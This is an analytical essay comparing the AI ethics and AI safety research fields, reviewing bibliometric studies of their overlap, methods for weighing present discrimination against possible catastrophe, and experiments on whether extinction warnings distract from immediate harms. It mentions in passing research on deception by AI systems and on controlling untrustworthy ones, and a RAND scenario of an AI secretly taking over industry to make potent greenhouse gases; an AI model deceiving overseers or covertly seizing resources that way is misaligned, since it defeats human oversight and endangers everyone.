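People can read and answer each other's work without ever writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore scored each paper on two scales from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. Treating scores of 1 and 2 as low gives four modes:

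| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A coexisting paper includes the other field's concerns alongside its own but does not discuss where the two fields disagree. A bridging paper discusses the disagreements and also tries to identify a problem the fields share. A confronting paper rejects the other field's framing, for instance by arguing that people who fear losing control of AI systems greatly overestimate how well those systems work. The counts leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

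OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna produced the scores. To check them, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 that it had labeled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. That raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

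The later figures are not an independent test, because the human raters had already read the model's arguments. The earlier figures are a better guide to how clear the categories are. The check on disengaged papers also sampled only 100 of them, so each mistake in the sample would represent about 34 in the whole collection, more than the total number of confronting papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but the 95.4% of papers counted as disengaged include any that the model found did not discuss the other field in substance. They instructed the model not to count shared topics alone, so an ethics paper about training chatbots to follow human values gets the lowest engagement score unless it addresses AI safety's positions. Most research papers are narrow. Someone testing whether a skin-cancer program works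 on darker skin has no reason to bring up loss of control, and leaving it out is not a refusal. The study doesn't give the equivalent figure for two neighbouring fields that get along well, which would be a helpful comparison. About 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers mention the other field at least once.

AI ethics papers confront the other field more often than AI safety papers do. They make up 26 of the 32 confronting papers, and among papers that mention the other field at all, 5.5% of ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9% of safety papers. This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other camp to be quiet came mostly from AI ethics. But the two collections contain different kinds of writing. The ethics conferences publish critical essays alongside technical work, while the safety collection leaves out online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment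 Forum, where safety researchers do much of their arguing. Even within AI ethics, bridging papers (21) are nearly as common as confronting ones (26).

The confronting papers also contain less disagreement than their label suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another language model to record the positions that the 163 papers in the rare modes take on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 recorded positions, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions, and only 1.4% contested it. Nobody checked these records against human judgment, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

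### Where the subjects meet

The two fields meet most directly over value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. One common method is reward modelling, in which developers train a model to predict which answers people prefer and then use its predictions to train the system. About 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confronting papers deal with reward modelling and related methods, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Moral reasoning is a topic in about 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confronting papers, compared with 10% of disengaged papers.

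Bridging papers typically take a method from AI safety and raise an ethical question about it, such as whose preferences the model should learn. Confronting papers raise the same question as an objection, expressing doubt that the values of people who disagree can be combined into a single training target. The two groups therefore often write about the same problem but disagree about whether it can be solved.

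About 20% of disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confronting ones do. The scoring rules may explain part of this difference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh told the model that a technical paper combining a fairness metric with a robustness technique does not integrate the fields unless it presents each as a concern of its field and connects them. Showing that a fragile system leads to discrimination was not enough by itself either. A paper on making face recognition work equally well for everyone in poor light could therefore address both concerns and still count as disengaged.

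Papers that engage with the other field also seem to raise discrimination as a danger more often but contribute methods for reducing it less often. Discrimination and related harms appear as a risk in 42% to 50% of papers in the three rare modes, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Only 18% to 25% of papers in those modes contribute fairness methods, compared with 30% of disengaged papers. These differences are not statistically significant, but they fit the broader pattern that the fields overlap on values and governance and rarely on engineering.

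Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of safety and ethics papers year by year and found that the two groups grew more similar, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. They caution that researchers' use of AI writing tools may have made all scientific prose more uniform.

### Growth, harm and race

Silva and Oduro defined safety more narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. They chose this definition because they think it decides which risks oblige AI companies to act. By their count, accepted safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, only about as fast as the conferences grew, and safety overtook ethics in 2025.

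Little of this safety research is directly about catastrophe. Interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and alignment training make up 72% of it. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers mainly concern biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deception by AI systems, or ways to control systems that may not be trustworthy. Silva and Oduro find this surprising in a field that publicly justifies itself by the risk of catastrophe. Much of the other work could still help prevent a catastrophe, and Silva and Oduro left out preprints and company reports, where laboratories publish many of their tests for dangerous capabilities. Even so, the argument over extinction seems to be a small part of what safety researchers present at conferences.

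The fields also rely on different evidence. About 94% of safety papers use automated measurements of models, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only 1% of safety papers use evidence from studies with human participants, compared with 10% of ethics papers. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm AI does to people or social groups, while 78% of ethics abstracts do.

Eight of the 2,182 safety papers (about 0.4%) mention race in their abstracts. Six of those mention it only as a feature of a dataset, and none names Black communities. Race comes up far more often in AI ethics, though still in a minority of abstracts. About 10% mention it, and fewer than 2% name Black communities.

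Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions help create the separation between the two communities, and they call the finding that race research belongs to ethics "partly true by construction". They told the language model to classify work on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. A study of a chatbot's racist answers would therefore usually count as ethics, which lowers the measured share of safety papers that mention race.

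They offer three measures that they say do not depend on the labels. One is the count of 8, but it does depend on them, because the labels determine which papers are among the 2,182. The vocabulary of the abstracts is a better test. Of the 254 papers from either field that focus on race, only 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety. Place of publication is better still, because it requires no judgment about what "safety" means. Three ethics conferences published 55% of these papers on race, but only 2.5% of all the papers. The four machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears, published 30 of the 254.

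Some papers could reasonably belong to either field. Several found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make a chatbot harmless, disadvantage speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro's method classifies these papers as ethics, and they take this as evidence that safety researchers do not treat racial harm as their problem, even when safety tools cause it. A reader who considers research on a safety tool's side effects to be safety research would count more than 8 papers.

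### How far the studies agree

All three studies find that work combining the two fields is rare. Roytburg and Miller label 9.5% of papers as mixed, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 3.7% as bridging or coexisting. Silva and Oduro find that 8.8% of the safety papers they examined describe harm in the vocabulary of ethics. These figures measure different things. The studies are also not fully independent, since they all include papers from the two main ethics conferences and used language models to sort them.

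The two studies classify ethics papers similarly but safety papers differently. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that both had classified. They put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers under ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers under safety. They labelled most of the other safety papers as reliability research on ordinary systems or as general machine learning. Many of the "safety" researchers in Roytburg and Miller's network are therefore engineers working on problems such as noisy data, and the 83.1% partly measures how rarely such engineers write papers with fairness researchers. That division of labour long predates the open letters and has little to do with extinction.

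None of the studies observed what policymakers do. Roytburg and Miller write that the split carries over into global policy. As an example, they say the International AI Safety Report largely neglects bias, but the January 2025 edition they cite covered it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh state that tensions between the fields shape which risks governments prioritize, but they leave funding and lobbying out of their analysis. Silva and Oduro say that AI safety has shifted political attention away from present harms, but a count of conference papers cannot confirm this. A minister can take advice from both fields even if their members never write a paper together, and a field with few papers can have great influence if its members are the ones the minister consults.

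## How can a present injustice be weighed against a possible catastrophe?

A minister who takes advice from both fields has one budget to divide, and so needs a way to compare a harm that is already happening with one that may never happen. Economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed several methods, which lead to different answers.

### Expected value and its two unknowns

The expected value of a measure is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can fund only one of two measures that cost the same. One is a testing programme for advanced AI models that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing all 8 billion people. The other is an audit of hiring software that will almost certainly prevent 10,000 wrongful job rejections. If the testing programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million, it saves 8 billion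 × 1/1,000,000, or 8,000 lives in expectation. If it lowers the chance by one in 100 million, it saves 80.

The choice depends on which of these two cases is right, yet nobody could tell them apart by watching what happens afterwards. Someone who thinks a death is as bad as 50 wrongful rejections should rate the testing programme as forty times as valuable as the audit at the higher figure, but less than half as valuable at the lower one.

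The exchange rate of 50 is also a guess. Governments usually compare different kinds of harm by converting them into money, and American agencies value one life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules. At that price, 8,000 lives are worth $80 billion, and the audit would match the testing programme only if each rejection it prevented were worth $8 million, which is more than most people would accept. But 80 lives are worth $800 million, or $80,000 per rejection. An applicant who finds similar work within a month loses far less, while one who stays unemployed for two years may lose more. Neither loss includes the insult of being turned away because of one's race.

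### Where the probabilities come from

Most published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are the opinions of people who have thought about it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) relies on the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over the next century. Ord multiplied two judgements, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that such AI would lead to existential catastrophe.

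Loi and colleagues object that these numbers are not probabilities in the sense that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. A coin's odds come from repeated trials, which nobody can run for an unprecedented event. They think expected-value reasoning ideally needs probabilities based on such trials, and that decimal points make estimates based on judgement look more authoritative than they are. Their claim about expected-value reasoning goes too far. A long tradition in decision theory works with degrees of belief, and governments rely on judgement to plan for nuclear war because they have no frequency to use. A government that refuses to estimate a risk must still decide how much to spend on it, and if it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were small or beyond its power to reduce.

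The second half has more support. Shulman and Thornley themselves note that AI researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in how the question was asked. Broad and Metz (2026) report another reason for doubt in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there, says that too many thinkers interpret every event through a story more than a decade old. A belief's age doesn't make it false, but if people learned it from one another, their answers are not independent, and a survey that treats them as independent will look more certain than it should.

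People outside the field have biases too. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why flying seems more dangerous than driving. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told them that if he had to choose between worrying about an AI and worrying about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions, he would pick the virus without hesitation.

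Whether a scenario counts as possible sometimes depends on a single assumption. A RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but it found extinction by greenhouse gases plausible because an AI might secretly manufacture very potent ones on a huge scale. An article in the Breakthrough Journal asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could not also build more warheads.

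The expected value of a policy depends on how much it lowers the risk. Surveys estimate how large the risk is, so better ones would not settle the choice between testing and auditing. Two officials could agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree about whether a testing programme reduces it by one part in a thousand or one in a billion.

### Counting future generations

Some longtermists hold that the far future should dominate decisions made now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, and a more cautious calculation in 2013. In the later calculation, he supposed that humanity never leaves Earth, keeps a population of only one billion, and lasts another billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, there would be 10 million billion future lives (10<sup>16</sup>). Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million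 would then save 100 million lives in expectation. With future lives included, the testing programme that saved 80 lives in the earlier calculation outweighs the audit at any exchange rate a reasonable person might choose.

This reasoning assumes that it is a great loss if people who might have lived are never born, and many people reject that assumption. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead lists whether it is true as the first question that decides how much extinction matters, then asks whether each additional period of human flourishing is worth less than the one before. Ord adds that a generation that let humanity end would also be failing the earlier generations whose work it inherited. That makes extinction worse than the deaths alone, but it doesn't justify multiplying the loss by a billion years.

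In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the premise about future people but disputes the arithmetic. Humanity would have to survive all 10 million centuries in Bostrom's billion years. To have even a one in 100 million chance of doing so, it would need to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. The reduction Bostrom presents as tiny therefore requires making the world roughly a hundred thousand times safer and keeping it that safe through centuries that nobody alive today controls.

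A government can more realistically lower the risk in its own century. How many lives that saves depends on what comes later. If every century carries the same extinction risk r, a humanity that survives this one can expect about 1/r centuries of life, counting this one. That is five centuries at a risk of 20% and a hundred at 1%. Thorstad's formula then reduces to

expected lives saved = f × N / r

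where f is the reduction in this century's risk and N the number of lives in a century. Taking N as 10 billion, the testing programme that lowers the risk by one in 100 million gives these results:

| Whom the calculation counts | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Everyone in Bostrom's billion-year future | 100 million |
| Future people, if each century carries a 0.1% risk | 100,000 |
| Future people, if each century carries a 1% risk | 10,000 |
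| Future people, if each century carries a 20% risk | 500 |
| The 8 billion people alive now | 80 |

Surviving this century is worth less if the risk in later centuries is higher. Thorstad points out that people who argue that preventing extinction matters enormously may therefore support their opponents' case when they stress how dangerous the world is.

Thorstad applies the same correction to a real proposal. The researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the cost per year of life saved if $250 billion were spent on protection against biological attacks and accidents. One of their three models gave between $18 and $50. When Thorstad assumed a 20% extinction risk in each century and counted only the reduction in this century's risk, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

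Longtermists can escape this result if humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls to almost nothing and stays there. Some expect AI itself to end this period. Loi and colleagues quote two longtermists who describe a "tempting plan" to make superintelligent AI safe and then let it solve humanity's other problems. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass, but doubt may not be enough to defeat the longtermist argument. Someone who gives Bostrom's long future only a 1% chance should still credit the testing programme with a million lives. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, mentions an estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> future lives, and with a number that large, even a one in a trillion chance would decide the comparison. Some philosophers take this as a reason to distrust expected value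 when probabilities are tiny and stakes are enormous.

Thorstad's last correction concerns how many people there will be. Bostrom and others base their estimates on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers look at how many children people will have. The world's fertility rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. If it settles at 1.66, as some forecasters expect, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, according to a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears. The testing programme would then save 200 to 300 future lives in expectation, which is a few times the present-day figure but far fewer than 100 million. Thorstad concedes that nobody can forecast birth rates over centuries with much confidence. He also concludes that if earlier authors overlooked three factors that change the answer so much,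 his own method probably leaves out others.

Even if the longtermist calculation were correct, a democratic government could not act on it without being voted out. Shulman and Thornley, who want more spending on catastrophe prevention, think the argument "overshoots". It would justify paying scientists to abandon any technology with a very small chance of ending humanity, building sealed underground colonies to restart civilisation, and cutting pensions and medical care to fund all this.

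### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley make their case without appealing to the interests of future generations, using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%), they derive a risk of at least 17% over a century and about 1.85% over a decade. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

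They propose a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses. If that benefit came ten years from now, it would be worth $646 billion today at 7% a year, the steepest discount rate agencies use. About 80% of it would go to Americans who are already alive. The benefit still exceeds the cost, even though all but one of the assumptions are unfavorable to the package.

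The exception is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley defend that figure by asking the reader to picture a thousand worlds like this one and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This claim is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it seems modest. If the true reduction were 0.06 points, the package would fail on these conservative assumptions.

The case also rests much more on pandemics than on AI. Nearly all of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list is for vaccines, protective equipment and a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion. They can justify the pandemic measures without forecasting an unprecedented event, because a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 occurs about once a century and Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.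 There is no such record for AI. On their conservative figures, $10 billion for AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can show that a given research programme would achieve it.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks instead how much a society should spend on existential risk from AI. His starting point is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his model, an average person divides their income between consumption now and a lower chance of dying in a one-time catastrophe. The best division satisfies

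s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If that life is worth $10 million, V is about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a risk of 1% and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of income would be worthwhile.

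The full calculation gives a higher figure. Jones assumes a 1% risk over ten years, of which spending could remove at most half, and assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, the best level rises to 29.5%.

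Jones doesn't claim to know these inputs, and he told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the exact right number. He ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including any risk from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. It was worth spending at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs, but in 33.1% it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did too little to reduce it. Assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, with the other assumptions unchanged, lowers the best amount to zero.

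One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. The figures differ because Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of projects that could start now, whereas Jones calculates how much would be worth spending if money reduced the risk at the rate he assumes. No one has evidence for that rate, and there may not be enough competent researchers or useful projects to spend that much on.

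These models avoid one of Loi and colleagues' objections, that counting endless future generations makes every present concern negligible. The stakes in the models are large but finite, so a present harm can be compared with them. The models also don't imply that money for reducing catastrophic risk should come from work on discrimination. In Jones's model, that money comes out of what people would otherwise consume, and a government could also take it from roads or defence.

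### Rights and the worst off

Loi and colleagues' other objection, which applies to all cost-benefit analysis, is that there is no market from which to infer the value of being treated as an equal. Economists infer the value of a life from what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and from the extra wages they demand for dangerous work. Some philosophers think looking for a similar market for equal treatment would be misguided. Deborah Hellman, for example, argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having lower moral standing than others. On that account, a qualified applicant whom a program rejects because of her race is wronged even if she finds a better job the next day, and a benefit to somebody else doesn't cancel the wrong. Loi and colleagues take the same view of basic rights in general.

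The resulting rule is to secure people's rights first and maximise benefits only with what remains. In the invented example, the audit comes first at either probability.

One difficulty is that the employer discriminates, not the minister. Most people who believe in rights hold that committing a wrong is worse than failing to prevent one, and the duty to prevent wrongs has to share a budget with other duties, including the duty to protect life. The rule is much stronger where the state itself uses the biased tool, as when a judge consults a skewed risk score. The state can then end its own wrongdoing by no longer using the tool, which takes nothing from the budget for catastrophe. It may also have a duty to repair past injustice, and Thorstad mentions the view that such duties take precedence over doing good for the far future. If the police arrested people in some neighbourhoods more readily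 than in others, and a program learned from the records, correcting the program is closer to repairing an injustice than to choosing a good cause.

A milder alternative keeps the sum but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view. Suppose the wrongly rejected applicants are mostly poor and each loss to them counts three times. The audit then matches the 80 lives if preventing a rejection is worth about $27,000 instead of $80,000, which could well reverse the decision. Against 8,000 lives, preventing a rejection would still need to be worth about $2.7 million. Weights of this size matter less than the estimated probability of catastrophe, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. It is also unclear whom the weights favour, because a person who dies in a catastrophe is about as badly off as anyone can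 be, and in most disasters the poor die first.

Small risks to everyone are harder to weigh. Some philosophers compare claims one person at a time and don't let many people's small claims add up to outweigh one person's large claim. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk of death by one in 100 million is worth ten cents to each person, and lowering it by one in a million is worth ten dollars. Nobody could reasonably insist on that benefit if it meant someone else lost a career, so the rejected applicant's claim is stronger. But the same reasoning would count against many vaccines and air-safety rules, which also improve each person's chance of survival only slightly. And if the catastrophe did happen, 8 billion people would each have the strongest possible complaint.

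The verdict also changes with the size of the risk. By Jones's figures, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which makes each person's claim serious even when considered on its own. People who reason from rights might add that it matters who creates the danger. A company that exposes everyone to a 1% chance of death for its own profit, without their consent, arguably violates their rights even if the disaster never happens. A theory of rights can therefore support strict rules on catastrophic risk, but someone still has to judge whether the risk is closer to 1% or one in 100 million.

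### Precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle hope to act without settling that question. A well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Supporters argue that this applies to AI because people can correct a biased program later but cannot reverse extinction or a permanent loss of control. If the warnings turn out to be false, a government can repeal its precautions and will have lost some money and time.

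The principle in this form requires little because it covers only cost-effective measures, and judging which measures are cost-effective requires the estimates the principle was meant to avoid. Stronger versions drop the cost-effectiveness condition. One is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Under that rule, lowering the chance of extinction has no value unless the chance falls to zero, so the testing programme has no advantage over the audit. But the rule would rank a measure that removed a last one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction above every hospital in the country.

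The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong precaution fails because it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Stopping AI development guards against loss of control, but it may also delay life-saving medicines, as the accelerationists warn, and leave a hostile government with the most capable systems. People can call either stopping or continuing precautionary, depending on which danger they mention. The mere possibility of disaster also does little to narrow the list of dangers to guard against. Broad and Metz list asteroids, eruptions from the sun and a sudden ice age among the ways humanity might end, and report that a gallon of suitably distributed anthrax could end it too. Governments don't treat all of these as emergencies, because they also consider how likely each one is and, in the case of anthrax, whether the threat of retaliation deters its use.

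A usable principle therefore needs a limit on how burdensome precautions may be and a threshold for when they apply, such as a mechanism that experts find credible and some observed step towards it. People can then debate whether the risk passes the threshold instead of its exact probability. That is easier to discuss, but people who read the same evidence differently may still disagree.

Precaution can apply to bias as well as to catastrophe. A regulator could require the maker of hiring software to show that the software treats applicants fairly before any employer uses it, so that rejected applicants don't have to prove the bias afterwards. This harm, too, may be hard to reverse, because most applicants wrongly rejected by a faulty program never find out.

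### Where the next unit of money does most good

Policymakers usually decide where to put the next million dollars or the next ten staff, and rarely have to choose outright between fairness and survival. To make that decision, they need to know what the extra money or staff would achieve in each area.

The first unit of spending often achieves the most. Jones assumes this in his model, so if one year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, a second year's GDP removes another quarter and a third year's removes another eighth. Audits probably follow a similar pattern, because a sensible agency starts with the most widely used program and the most obvious faults.

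Suppose the government in the example can fund two units of work. The first unit of testing lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million, and the second lowers it by half that amount. The first audit prevents 10,000 wrongful rejections, and the second prevents another 2,000.

| How the government spends two units | Expected lives saved | Wrongful rejections prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Both on testing | 120 | 0 |
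| One on each | 80 | 10,000 |
| Both on audits | 0 | 12,000 |

People who think a death is as bad as 100 wrongful rejections and people who think it is as bad as 200 would make opposite choices if they had only one unit to spend. If they had two, both groups would spend one on each problem, because that is the best split for anyone who thinks a death is as bad as between 25 and 250 rejections. They can therefore agree on the budget without resolving their moral disagreement.

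Marginal reasoning doesn't always favour funding both concerns. At $10 million a life, those rates mean that preventing one wrongful rejection is worth between $40,000 and $400,000, and someone who values it at $10,000 would spend both units on testing. The right split also depends on how much testing lowers the probability of catastrophe. If the first unit lowered it by one in a million and the second by half that, both should go to testing unless a death were less bad than 2.5 wrongful rejections. Marginal reasoning favours funding both when their returns are of roughly similar size and fall quickly, which has to be checked in each case.

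How much good extra funding does can depend on how much a field already has. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the National Science Foundation, far less than the $10 billion they think AI safety and governance might need. Where public money is that scarce, the most promising projects may still lack funding. An equality regulator with nobody able to examine an algorithm could be in the same position, and hiring its first engineer might do more good than hiring the fiftieth at a well-funded safety institute.

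Staff and legislative time are harder than money to shift between bias and catastrophic risk. An expert in employment discrimination can't easily take over tests for help with biological weapons, so cutting one team helps the other less than one would expect from the headcount. A parliament may pass only one major law on AI in several years. It can address both concerns in that law, but including the second adds months of negotiation, during which the law protects people from neither.

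## Does warning of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of warnings about extinction think that attention to existential risk already draws attention, money or law-making away from present harms. This is the distraction claim. *Nature* made it in a June 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complain that speculation about the future distracts society from the "discussion, research and regulation" of problems such as discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

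Warnings of catastrophe could draw attention away from present harms whether or not the risk is real. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, disputes the argument that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete. Readers who agree with him will think any attention to that prospect is wasted, even if it takes no supporters from campaigns against bias. Readers who think the risk is large may accept some diversion as justified. The distraction claim is that present harms would have received more if fewer people had warned of extinction. Whether that is true depends on what present harms are supposed to have lost.

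| Version of the claim | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People worry less about present harms after hearing warnings of catastrophe than they otherwise would |
| Media coverage | Journalists write less about present harms when they write more about extinction, allowing for how much they write about AI overall |
| Research money | Funders cut grants for work on present harms, or raise them more slowly, because they have turned to catastrophic risk |
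| Law-making | Legislators drop, delay or weaken a measure on a present harm because catastrophic risk took its place |

### What the experiments on public concern found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first version directly. The two political scientists ran three survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people from the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

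One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

In the first study, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixes up how probable a harm is and how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed participants' ratings.

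| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look statistically significant by chance. After they corrected for this, three effects in the table remained significant: both increases in the first row, and the 0.18 increase in the second. Warnings of catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, and in one study slightly more worried about immediate harms too.

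The only result that supports the distraction claim comes from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. The drop was 0.42 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study, which was larger, did not replicate this result. It found a rise of 0.11 points, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.45. This implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect among those participants could be anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, and a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely. But the third study had no British participants, and the article gives no separate results for the two countries, so an effect confined to Britain remains possible. The article also gives no separate results for men and women, although the samples were balanced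 for gender.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm as having about equal impact.

These experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines once. Seeing such headlines every day for a year might have a different effect, because the worry could build up or wear off. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm as very worrying, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and committees can hold only a limited number of hearings. Participants in the first two studies also ranked the risks and could support a petition, but the article tests the distraction claim only with the three ratings.

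The participants were also not officials. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true", and quotes Hoes's equally unqualified statement that existential risks "do not distract from immediate harms". In a University of Zurich press release, she said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as settling what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

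Longer exposure has at least some effect on fear of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people who attended a lecture event at Harvard. After the event, their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and more of them agreed that the risk should be a global priority. Most were already alarmed when they arrived, though, so their answers are a poor guide to how the wider public would respond.

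Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that warnings of extinction don't hold the public's attention especially well and have not led to sustained public action. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. In their message tests, concern rose more when the subject was lost jobs, strained relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction compete only weakly with other issues for public concern. But discrimination is not one of those three subjects, so a campaign that follows their advice could still leave it out.

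The public-concern version of the claim therefore does badly on the evidence from brief exposure. Nobody has yet shown what years of warnings do.

### How the public ranks the risks

Polls can seem to show that the public considers extinction the most important AI risk. In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% said the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control. But 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

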